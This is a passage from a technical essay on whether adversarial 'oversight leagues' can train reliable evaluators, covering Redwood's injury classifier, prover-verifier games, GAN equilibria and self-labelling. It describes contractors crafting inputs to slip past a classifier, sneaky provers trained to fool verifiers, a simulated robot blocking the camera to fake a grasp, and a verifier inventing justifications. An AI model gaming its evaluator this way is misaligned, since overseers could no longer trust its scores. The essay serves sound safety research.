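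*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the classifier while the agent is learning. The operator confirms successes as they occur. Confirmed images become positives, and all others become "provisional weak negatives". The classifier can reward the agent without a confirmation, but its own judgement never becomes a positive label, so training can't reinforce a confident mistake by treating it as a success.

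The cost is that any success the operator misses becomes a mislabelled negative. Zhang and colleagues write the chance that an image o gets a confirmation as

Pr(confirmed | o) = q(o) × Pr(success | o),

where q(o) is the chance that the operator confirms a real success. If q is the same for every image, the classifier still learns to rank images correctly. If not, it may rank them wrongly. Suppose one image has a 90% chance of showing a success, but the operator confirms only 30% of such cases because the view is poor. Another has a 50% chance, and the operator confirms 80%. The confirmation rates are 27% and 40%, so the classifier learns to prefer the worse image.

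The researchers tested EvoHIL on six tasks with two kinds of robot arm and changed the lighting during the tests. After each change, the updated classifier recovered agreement with the operator, while a frozen classifier's agreement stayed poor. The researchers measured agreement with the operator's confirmations, not with actual success, because they accept that the two can differ.

### People labelling attacks on a text classifier

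Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) also gave the same division a serious test on language in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They used human attackers because an attempt to train a language model as the attacker had failed.

The researchers started with 166,210 labelled story excerpts and ran three rounds of attacks. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, submitting one only if they believed that someone got hurt but the classifier rated the chance of injury below 5%. GPT-3 then paraphrased the successful examples. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements. After each round, people labelled the new examples and the researchers trained a new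 classifier on everything collected so far.

| Source of the attack | Training examples | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

These percentages are a good argument for independent labels. All the examples had got past the classifier, yet the labellers found an injury in only about a third of them. If the researchers had counted every successful attack as an injury, many labels would have been wrong. It isn't clear how many, because labellers could also answer "unsure", which counted as injurious in training. According to a later account of the project, 79% of the rewrites counted as injurious, which still leaves 21% that people judged safe.

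Training on the attacks made the classifier harder to fool. The average time a contractor needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On 100,033 ordinary excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury, the original and final classifiers each missed two injuries. Adversarial training did no visible damage on these excerpts, but they left almost no room to show an improvement.

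A few months later, Ziegler, posting as dmz, was much more critical in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). The project had aimed for a system that never let an injury through, and it "fell well short of that target". Random failures were no rarer than before. A colleague took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

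The main problem seems to have been the narrow range of examples, not the labels. Most examples were borderline because contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. Many contractors also found one simple tactic and repeated it. The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the rewrites, so it had little chance to learn to block a tactic, which would have made contractors look for another. dmz suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. Accurate labels can't make up for examples that cover only a small part of what might go wrong. An agent can make far more attempts than a contractor, which is an argument for letting one search, although trained attackers also tend to repeat themselves.

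### Combining people and known answers

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, developers can tell that a solution is wrong without asking anyone, though they may still need a person to find the mistake. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used both answer checks and human labels to train an evaluator that scores each step of a solution. The researchers ranked solutions with their current best evaluator and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. This is close to VICE-RAQ's rule, except that checking final answers has already removed most of the good outputs.

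The resulting dataset has about 800,000 labelled steps from 75,000 solutions. Most of the solutions are wrong because they were selected to be, but small-scale tests suggested that this selection still improved the evaluator. The process is expensive, however, and a known answer can also provide the label by itself.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained an evaluator in a contest of this kind at OpenAI. The prover, a language model, writes solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the verifier, a much smaller model, scores them. Depending on its prompt, the prover acts either as a helpful prover, which should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or as a sneaky prover, which should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

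Each round has two parts:

1. Train a new verifier on solutions from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of the solutions are correct and half incorrect, and a program labels them by comparing the final answer with the known one.
2. Train a new prover in both roles against that verifier.

Both models go back to their starting point every round, so only the verifier's training data changes. Keeping solutions from earlier rounds stops the verifier from forgetting old tricks, which is also the purpose of Bricman's past exploitation. The verifier and the prover train on different problems.

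The researchers tried two main reward functions for the prover. V is the verifier's score, and V′ is V minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution suits its role if it is correct and the prover is helpful, or incorrect and the prover is sneaky.

- Signed reward: −1 if V′ is zero or below. Otherwise V′ if the solution suits the role, and −V′ if it doesn't.
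- Gated reward: V if the solution suits the role, and −2 if it doesn't. In practice −2 was below any score the verifier gave.

The signed reward puts more emphasis on being convincing than the gated reward does. Under the signed reward, an incorrect sneaky solution that scores below average earns −1, while a correct one that scores 0.5 above average earns −0.5. Under the gated reward, the incorrect solution would always earn more.

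The signed reward worked better, although the gated one is closer to the theory. With the gated reward, the sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slower to make them convincing, and the two roles developed different styles. A verifier can then score well by recognising which role wrote a solution, without checking the mathematics. To measure the difference in style, the researchers trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. With the signed reward, it separated them almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last round. With the gated reward, it could separate them throughout.

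This is the same problem as a discriminator that learns the lighting, and it occurred even though the labels came from known answers. An accurate label doesn't stop an evaluator from learning an easier clue that correlates with the label. The good and bad examples also have to resemble each other in everything except the quality being labeled.

### What the theorem says

Kirchner and colleagues also prove what a perfect outcome of the game would be. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z answers problem x correctly and 0 otherwise. The verifier gives each solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1, and it minimizes its loss only when v equals c on the solutions that the two provers write. Each prover gets a higher reward for any solution that suits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that suit its role, the reward rises with the verifier's score.

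The theorem concerns an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its scores first, knowing that the provers will respond as well as they can. In game theory this is a Stackelberg equilibrium. A verifier and a helpful prover belong to one exactly when two conditions hold:

- Completeness: the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier gives each of its solutions a score of 1.
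- Soundness: the verifier gives a score of 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover could write.

The argument for soundness is by contradiction. A verifier that judged every solution correctly would have zero loss, so the verifier's loss must be zero at equilibrium. Suppose it still gave some incorrect solution a score of 0.3. Because the verifier's loss is zero, the sneaky prover's current solution must be either incorrect with a score of 0 or correct with a score of 1. In both cases, the prover would earn more by switching to the solution that scores 0.3, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

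The theorem assumes that provers can write any solution, which real language models can't do. It also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium.

The theorem's proof doesn't depend on what "correct" means, which matters when applying it beyond mathematics. If c stood for the verdicts of a fixed judge, the same steps would show that the verifier rejects everything the judge rejects, including good outputs rejected by mistake. The contest extends the labels to every case a prover could find, but their accuracy has to come from outside the contest.

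Completeness also covers only the helpful prover's solutions, so a verifier could reject every other correct solution and still satisfy both conditions. This may be acceptable for a mathematics problem, where one clear solution is enough. It would be a serious flaw in an evaluator of human values, because people want many different things and a single prover might not produce them all.

### How robust the verifier became

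The theorem's soundness covers every possible prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes this from a low average error over a set of tasks. An experiment can test only particular attackers. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers, separate from the helpful one, against verifiers from five rounds. They used three rewards (the signed reward, the gated reward and the verifier's score alone) and trained each attacker for up to 8,000 steps.

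Verifier size made a large difference. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of the attacks succeeded after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, attackers using the signed reward or the plain score could still fool it until round 4. Training was unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a prover of the same size can more easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues warn that poor settings might also explain the results at both extremes.

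They also ran the contest with the plain score as the reward. There was no sneaky role, so the prover simply optimized the verifier's score until its accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier then trained on the prover's correct and incorrect solutions. Of their experiments, this one is closest to ordinary reward hacking followed by repair. In later rounds, verifiers generally took longer to exploit, but they only sometimes became more robust to the signed and gated attackers.

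### Whether people could check the solutions

The game in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) was meant mainly to make solutions easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of whether a solution was correct, with 45 seconds for each. They became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, although the prover had become much better at mathematics. By contrast, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer.

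People also found sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their judgments.

The helpful prover was clear, but its accuracy improved only half as much as with training for correct answers alone. This loss is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids most of it by using two models. A solver trains only for correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form the verifier can check, keeping the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the right answer so that it can avoid it, writes convincing arguments for wrong answers.

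Their theorem is similar to the earlier one, but completeness no longer requires the solver to be right. At equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer. The verifier accepts the translator's solution whenever that answer is correct and rejects every incorrect solution.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
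| Older game, with a single prover | 22.3% |

The first two figures for the trained solver are nearly equal because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The comparison with the older game is less reliable because Kim and Lee's single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge may also have lowered its accuracy. Separating the two jobs clearly preserves accuracy, but the benefit to human oversight is still unproven. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, although the translations did look shorter and better organised.

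### What happens when the outside labels are random

*RLAC* (2025) directly tested how much a contest depends on its outside labels. In this system, a generator writes a short biography, and a critic picks out a fact that is probably wrong. An outside checker again makes the final decision, by comparing that fact with Wikipedia. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets the reward. Otherwise, the generator does.

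RLAC needed far fewer checks because it checked only the suspicious facts. For eight-sentence biographies by a model with 8 billion parameters, it used 76,800 checks, compared with 438,949 for a method that checked every fact. RLAC also had a slightly higher share of correct facts, at 88.9% compared with 86.7%.

The researchers then replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones in a smaller model:

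| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Real verdicts, frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Real verdicts, critic also trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With random verdicts, the contest gave slightly worse results than no training. With real verdicts, even a frozen critic raised accuracy, though partly because the generator wrote fewer facts. Also training the critic let the generator include more correct facts with nearly the same accuracy. Random verdicts are an extreme case because they contain no information, and the experiment didn't test labels that are mostly right but biased in one direction. Still, the experiment suggests that the outside labels account for most of the gain in accuracy.

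### Where outside labels run out

Both sources are most reliable when judging is easy. A person can see at a glance whether a mug is on a coaster, and a program can compare a number with a known answer. Both are less reliable on harder cases, even when the task is fairly simple.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of video clips to teach a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A second camera might have solved this, but asking a person about the top-scoring state wouldn't have, because the person would have made the same mistake as the evaluator.

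A known answer can be misleading too, because a solution may reach it through bad reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) checked for this in about 230,000 responses from one pass of training. A reward model with extra context judged that 20,600 of them, or 8.9%, had the right final answer but contained mistakes in the reasoning. A verifier that learns from final answers alone would treat all of these as positives. Proofs often have no final answer to compare, and many of the labels used to train DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and checks proofs, came from models.

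Questions about human values usually have no known answer. A prover-verifier game can't define its roles for such questions, since both provers' rewards depend on whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less relevant where ground truth is too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest training on subjects with known answers and hoping that the model will also write checkable solutions in other subjects.

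This hope has some support, because training against a small model made solutions easier for people to judge, even though the training didn't target that directly. If the same happened in other subjects, people could reliably label outputs that they can't judge today. But the evidence comes from one set of grade-school problems. Clear reasoning also can't fully settle questions about values. A well-explained plan for a dam can show people who would get electricity and who would lose their homes, but they may still disagree about whether to build it.

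That leaves people's own judgements as the main outside source of labels. The oversight leagues proposal assumes that human overseers can't keep up with a capable agent. VICE-RAQ partly answers this concern, because one answer for every 250 states was enough, and a person could keep up with that. However, choosing questions well reduces how many are needed without making them easier to answer. As an evaluator improves, the bad outputs that still score highly become harder for people to recognise. Redwood's contractors took twice as long to find failures in the final classifier, and the failures they found were subtler. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to spot. An evaluator of human values would eventually need answers about cases on which people are slow, divided or wrong, and choosing better questions or adding more negative examples can't provide those answers.

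## Whether the contest settles, and on which evaluator

An oversight league is supposed to work without people's answers to hard cases. It can do so only if training settles, and settles on an evaluator that people would want.

### Many evaluators fit the same examples

Bricman summed up the argument against leagues by quoting a reader's comment that there might be "many different 'limits' of the oversight process", all consistent with the initial examples. A limit here is the evaluator that training would approach if the contest ran forever. The reader saw no reason to expect training to reach one that people want.

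Suppose people want an agent that explains medical test results, and they start a league with a thousand good explanations. By chance, every patient was healthy, so all the explanations are accurate and welcome. Evaluator T accepts any accurate explanation, while Evaluator W accepts only accurate explanations that are also welcome.

| Explanation | Label in training | Evaluator T | Evaluator W |
|---|---|---|---|
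| Accurate, good news | Positive | Accepts | Accepts |
| Inaccurate, good news | Negative | Rejects | Rejects |
| Inaccurate, bad news | Negative | Rejects | Rejects |
| Accurate, bad news | None | Accepts | Rejects |

T and W agree on every positive and on every negative the agent has produced. But when a patient has cancer, T accepts an explanation that makes this clear, and W rejects it.

An evaluator can accept or reject these four kinds of explanation in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The positives rule out half, and the two kinds of negative leave only T and W. More generally, if the positives lack k kinds of good output, 2ᵏ evaluators still fit the data after the agent has exposed every bad output. With ten kinds missing, 1,024 evaluators fit, and only one accepts every good output.

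Training is more likely to produce some of these evaluators than others. T's rule is simpler than W's, so a neural network might well learn T. But the easiest rule to learn isn't always the one people intended. In Xu and Denil's robot experiments, for example, an ordinary discriminator learned to recognise particular recordings instead of success.

### Preferences as a hidden quantity

The commenter who worried about the "Like" button made the related objection that what people want is a latent variable, a quantity that never appears in the data but that a model includes to explain it. An evaluator would have to find that variable inside a model of people, and "not just any model will do".

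The thousand explanations might come from someone who values knowing the truth, or from someone who values reassurance but hates discovering later that it was false. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so a model of the person could use either and still fit all the data. The commenter added that people have opinions about what their preferences are and how to reason about them, and would want the model to mostly respect those opinions. A league's examples don't test whether the model does this.

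Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, has an exact version of this problem. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on a 1999 proof that many rewards lead to the same best behaviour. Let r be the reward for moving from state s to state s′, and let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. The new reward

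r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

makes the same behaviour best, where γ is the discount on later rewards.

A robot is at the entrance of a building. A left turn leads to a charging station, a right turn leads to a dead end, and the robot can't turn back. One reward gives 1 point for reaching the station. Another gives 0.9 for turning left and 0.1 for reaching the station, which is the first reward shaped with Φ = 0.9 in the left corridor, Φ = 0 elsewhere and no discount. Under both, the best plan is to turn left and go to the station. If someone then moves the station to the end of the right corridor, the best plan under the first reward is to turn right, but under the second it is still to turn left.

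In the original building, neither more demonstrations nor failed attempts labelled as bad would separate the two rewards, because both rank reaching the station above everything else the robot can do there.

Fu, Luo and Levine partly solved the problem by allowing the learned reward to depend only on the robot's state. They proved that, in certain environments, this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state. Their method did about as well as GAIL at ordinary imitation and far better when the environment changed after training. The researchers identified the right reward by making an assumption about its form rather than by using additional data. It isn't obvious what assumption would do the same for human values, since people often care about how a result came about as well as the result itself.

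### What the agent can expose

A defender of leagues could reply that counting evaluators overlooks what the adversary does. The agent searches for examples the evaluator misjudges rather than supplying random ones, so a bad evaluator should not survive for long.

This is a good reply for evaluators that are too lenient. For example, an evaluator that accepts any good news, accurate or not, fits all thousand positives, but an agent that trains against it will soon tell every patient they are healthy. Once those explanations enter training as negatives, the evaluator no longer fits the data.

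It doesn't work against W, which scores good outputs too low. An agent that trains against W gets no reward for accurate bad news, so it stops writing any, and the disagreement between T and W never shows up in its outputs.

An agent that trains against T writes accurate explanations that contain bad news. These help only if someone labels them as good, but a league adds only negatives. If the league labels everything the agent writes as bad, it mislabels these explanations and pushes the evaluator away from T, the right answer, and towards W.

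Searching also can't settle a difference that the labels don't reflect. If the judge sees only the text of each explanation, an explanation based on the patient's scan gets the same label as a lucky guess with the same wording. One evaluator might distinguish between the two and another might not, but the labels will fit both evaluators equally well, however many examples the agent produces. More examples also won't expose errors that the judge makes consistently, which raises the separate problem of telling people's values apart from their mistakes.

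### The evaluator at equilibrium

The best-known proof that a contest of this kind can settle comes from the paper that introduced GANs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, showed that when the discriminator is as good as possible, the quantity that the generator minimises equals

−log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_ref, p_agent).

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when its distribution exactly matches that of the references. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this optimum if both models are flexible enough, the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, and the generator's distribution changes in small steps. They acknowledged that real networks lack this guarantee, because training adjusts a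 network's parameters and not the distribution itself.

The proof is about the generator. At the end point, the ideal discriminator gives a score of 0.5 to everything and no longer ranks anything. Suppose 95% of the reference answers are good and 5% are bad, and nothing else distinguishes them from the agent's answers. The best discriminator gives these scores as the agent improves:

| Agent's answers that are good | Score for a good answer | Score for a bad answer |
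|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.83 |

The discriminator is most useful while the agent is poor and useless once the agent matches the references. If the agent somehow became better than the references, the discriminator would score bad answers higher, because they would then be more typical of the references.

A generator can therefore be good without the evaluator being good. This matters for a league, whose aim is an evaluator that represents human values. Developers of image generators can ignore the problem, since they use the generator and can throw the discriminator away.

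Other designs can avoid an uninformative end point. Fu, Luo and Levine consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward because it ends up outputting 0.5 for every input, and they use a discriminator with a fixed form similar to VICE's. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent trained with an earlier version of this design converges to producing each course of behaviour with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is the learned reward. R still ranks behaviours, but by how often experts do them. If experts do A twice as often as B, A's reward is higher by log 2, or about 0.69, even if B is just as good.

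Labelling outputs by quality also helps. In the prover-verifier theorem, the verifier ends up scoring the helpful prover's solutions 1 and every incorrect solution 0. Labelling outputs by who produced them is what causes an evaluator to stop distinguishing between them at equilibrium. Adversarial training that uses other labels doesn't have to end that way.

### Evidence from image generators

GANs produce flawed images but still get close to a distribution that nobody could write down, such as photographs of faces, and Bricman counted this in favour of leagues. But Bricman didn't know how GANs compared with image generators trained only on positive examples, and suggested this comparison as a test of whether an adversary helps.

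Diffusion models learn to remove noise added to real images, so they need no discriminator and no negatives. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) compared a diffusion model with 100 million parameters to BigGAN-deep, a GAN of the same size. The GAN did better on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, but worse on recall, which measures how much of the variety in the real images a generator covers.

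A few months later, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) reported the best FID on every task it tested. Individual images from the diffusion model looked about as good as the GAN's, but the diffusion samples were more varied. They included close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, and a tench with nobody holding it, all missing from the GAN's samples.

Adversarial training was still useful for diffusion models, which needed many steps to make a good image. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) combined a diffusion model with a GAN to reduce the number of steps. On a test with 25 separate clusters of points, the combined model covered every cluster, while an ordinary GAN missed many of them.

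Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, trained a generator that makes an image in one step, as a GAN does, but without an adversary. Training moves each generated image towards nearby real images and away from other generated ones, using a separate, pre-trained image encoder to measure distance. The generator reached an FID of 1.54 on ImageNet, a record for one-step methods.

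The negatives here are the generator's own outputs, so negatives of this kind can be useful without any evaluator learning from them. If the generated images match the real ones, the two forces cancel and the images stop moving. But Deng and colleagues point out that the forces can also cancel when the images don't match, so the process can stop without reaching its target. They give conditions under which this shouldn't happen with their method.

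These results weaken the argument from GANs, because an adversary evidently isn't necessary for learning a distribution that nobody can describe. They count less directly against leagues, because ImageNet contains over a million photographs, whereas a league might start with a few thousand positives. The discriminator also isn't necessarily the reason the flamingos are missing. By the formula for the ideal discriminator, a kind of image that the references contain and the generator never produces should score close to 1, but a GAN can still miss it if the generator fails to find it.

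### Cycling and forgetting

A contest may also never settle. Suppose x is how much longer the agent's answers are than the references, and y is how strongly the evaluator favours long answers. The agent tries to increase xy and the evaluator tries to reduce it. The only balance point is x = y = 0, where the lengths match and the evaluator ignores length. If both take a small step of size η at the same time, then

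x_new = x + ηy and y_new = y − ηx,

and so x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The distance from the balance point grows at every step, by about 64% over 100 steps when η = 0.1. The answers get longer until the evaluator starts penalising length, then shorter until it starts rewarding length again, and each swing is wider than the last. If the players update in turn instead of simultaneously, they circle the balance point without getting closer.

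Forgetting, which training on past exploits is meant to prevent, makes this worse. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that a GAN's discriminator has no access to earlier generators' output, and *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) explains that the generator can return to fakes the discriminator has forgotten. The discriminator's loss may look healthy throughout, because each version does well against the current generator.

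Language models can get stuck in the same loop. Cai and colleagues found that without a store of past answers, their critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 training steps. The critic eventually labeled nearly every comparison a tie, which left the agent with nothing to learn from.

With the store, training was stable on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, but not on poetry. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may score very different answers highest at different points in training. If so, the evaluator a league produces would depend partly on when training stops.

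### Training against past opponents

The usual remedy is to keep some examples from earlier opponents in the training data. Cai and colleagues draw half of the critic's comparisons from stored data and half from the agent's current answers.

For an ordinary discriminator, the same mixture would also prevent the uniform 0.5. If half the negatives come from the current agent and half from past agents, its best score is

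D = p_ref / (p_ref + ½p_agent + ½p_past).

If the agent now matches the references exactly, an old failure that never appears among the references scores 0, so the evaluator still rejects it. But the evaluator also penalises good outputs that used to be common. A good output scores 0.67 if past agents never produced it, but 0.33 if they produced it three times as often as it appears among the references.

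AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that inspired Bricman, had a more elaborate system. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes four players that learn at the same time. The main agent plays against the whole league, including saved copies of earlier players, and faces an opponent more often the more that opponent beats it. The main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main agent, and two league exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. When an exploiter wins often enough or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and may reset the exploiter to an agent that imitates human players.

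AlphaStar beat top professionals, but strong human players later beat it easily with unusual strategies, such as building cannons near its base at the start of the game. Huang and colleagues rebuilt the system and found that the exploiters gradually lost their ability to find the main agent's weaknesses. They suggest that exploring the whole range of strategies freely becomes too hard once the main agent is strong.

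The solution was to give some exploiters a specific strategy to follow, taken from records of human games. Some of these exploiters refine the main agent's best strategies, while others practise strategies it hasn't yet learned to carry out. With these changes and a component that predicts what the opponent is doing, the new system won 35 of 65 games against four leading professionals and used much less computing power than AlphaStar.

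This is encouraging for using leagues to train a strong player, but it also shows how a league can appear to have settled when it hasn't. If the exploiters stop finding weaknesses, the main agent may have none left, or the exploiters may have become too weak to find them. In StarCraft, outsiders could find out which by playing against the agent, because the game's rules determine who wins. People also provided the directions for the better exploiters. A league about human values would have no rules to determine the winner and no collection of human games to draw on.

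Stability and performance also depend on how training uses past opponents. One researcher interested in debate training, where two models argue and a judge picks a winner, recently compared three approaches using small neural networks that played noughts and crosses. Training only against the current opponent was unstable and gave the worst results. Training for the best average result against four saved opponents was smoother but had sudden jumps. Training against whichever of the four was strongest was the most stable and gave the best results.

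A player's average win rate can rise even as it gets worse against one opponent. Suppose it wins 90% of its games against each of three old opponents and 10% against a fourth, for an average of 70%. A change that raises the three high rates to 95% and lowers the fourth to zero increases the average to about 71%, although the player now always loses to the fourth opponent. Training against the strongest opponent would penalise that change. The experiment used a very simple game, though, and saving many copies of a large language model takes a lot of storage.

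Agents also forget, even without an opponent. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) studied language models learning mathematics and coding by ordinary reinforcement learning. Replaying a model's past successes led to higher final rewards in all six settings for which the paper reports reward curves, and better preserved the share of problems the model could solve at least once in many attempts. In a contest, an agent that forgets a strategy stops exposing the flaw the strategy exploited, so developers may need to store old agents as well as old outputs.

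### Who moves first

The order in which the players commit to their strategies can also affect whether a contest has a useful end point. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies an earlier version of the prover-verifier game, in which a single prover always argues that the answer to a question is "yes" and the verifier tries to give the correct answer. A reliable way of checking must let some prover convince the verifier whenever "yes" is correct, and let no prover convince it when "yes" is wrong.

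Anil and colleagues proved the following results for games in which the players choose their strategies before they see the question:

| Who commits first | What an equilibrium guarantees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A reliable way of checking | Nothing |
| Both at once | Nothing, though every reliable way of checking is an equilibrium | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover | Nothing | The prover sends useless messages |

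A prover that commits first does best by sending uninformative messages. Suppose half the correct answers are "yes", and the prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". With uninformative messages, the verifier assigns 0.5 every time and the prover's loss is 0.69. With informative messages, the verifier might assign 0.99 when "yes" is correct and 0.01 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 2.31. The average is higher because the prover's loss is so large on the questions where "yes" is wrong.

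When the prover and verifier commit to their strategies at the same time, the verifier may ignore the prover. The prover then has no reason to send useful messages, so the verifier has no reason to start paying attention, and neither can improve by changing strategy alone. A verifier that commits first can avoid this by accepting only messages it can check. The prover's best response is then to send good evidence whenever there is any.

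The game also fails if the verifier knows the question when it chooses its strategy, because it can then settle on the right answer to that question without learning anything about checking.

Anil and colleagues trained the prover and verifier as if both chose their strategies at the same time, because calculating the prover's full response to every change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. High accuracy during training didn't show that they had reached a good equilibrium, since the verifier might have learned to spot some habit of the prover's that gave the answer away. To check, they froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or directly optimised the prover's messages.

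In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of it. The prover learned to send the location of the sign. Once the verifier was frozen, its "yes" answers were right 100% of the time against the retrained prover and 99% against the optimised messages. A verifier that had trained only with a helpful prover scored 0% on both tests. Developers could test a league's evaluator in the same way, although passing would show only that those attacks had failed.

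In a league, neither player clearly commits first, since both keep changing. Future exploitation, in which the evaluator accounts for how the agent will respond, gives the evaluator something like the first move. For this reason, it is probably the best-motivated of Bricman's signals. But the theorem assumes that the verifier trains on correct answers. Moving first can't determine whether the contest settles on evaluator T or W, because they differ only on accurate bad news, for which the league has no label.

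## Whether an evaluator can label its own hard cases

An oversight league can't converge on the right evaluator without correct labels for the outputs that are hardest to judge, and people can supply only a few of these labels. The evaluator, or another copy of the same model, could label these outputs instead. How well this works depends on both how often the model mislabels them and how good the agent has become.

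Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of outputs, good and bad alike, and developers show it the agent's 1,000 highest-scoring outputs. If half of them are bad, the judge correctly rejects 475 of the 500 bad outputs and wrongly rejects 25 of the 500 good ones. Of the resulting 500 negatives, 5% are mislabelled. Now suppose the agent has improved and only 50 of the 1,000 are bad. The judge correctly rejects about 47 of these and wrongly rejects about 47 of the 950 good ones, so half of the negatives are mislabelled, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

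If b is the share of outputs that are bad and ε is the judge's error rate, the mislabelled share of the negatives is

ε(1 − b) / (ε(1 − b) + (1 − ε)b).

| Bad outputs among those judged | Mislabelled share of the negatives, ε = 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 84% |

As the agent improves, a larger share of the outputs that the judge labels as negatives are actually good. When bad outputs become as rare as the judge's mistakes, half of the negatives are mislabelled. If 5% of outputs are bad and the judge catches 95% of them, it can wrongly reject only about one in 380 good outputs while keeping the mislabelled share of negatives at 5%.

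The calculation also probably understates the judge's error rate, because it uses a rate measured on ordinary outputs rather than on outputs that an agent found by searching for mistakes. An evaluator that labels its own cases has a more basic problem, because it gives hard negatives high scores by definition and would mark all of them as good if it used those scores as labels. It has to judge outputs more accurately when it labels them than when it scores them.

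### More effort on the label than on the score

An evaluator can reach a better verdict by spending more computation on it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematical proofs and is the best case for self-labelling so far. A verifier reads a proof, lists any flaws and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. A generator then trains to write proofs that score well. As the generator improves, it writes flawed proofs that the verifier may pass on a single reading, and the verifier most needs to learn from these proofs.

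The labelling procedure works as follows:

1. The verifier analyses the proof n separate times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the system runs m second checks, which ask whether the flaw is real and justifies the score. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
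4. If no analysis turns up a genuine flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they give no error rate.

The second check relies on the fact that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If someone claims that the fourth line of a proof divides by zero, a reader only has to look at the fourth line. The check also fixed a weakness in the verifier's own training. At first, the verifier earned its reward just for matching the experts' score, so it could give a bad proof the right score and invent the reasons. After Shao and colleagues added the second check to the reward, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no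 loss of accuracy in the scores. (The model that does the second checks also measured this improvement.)

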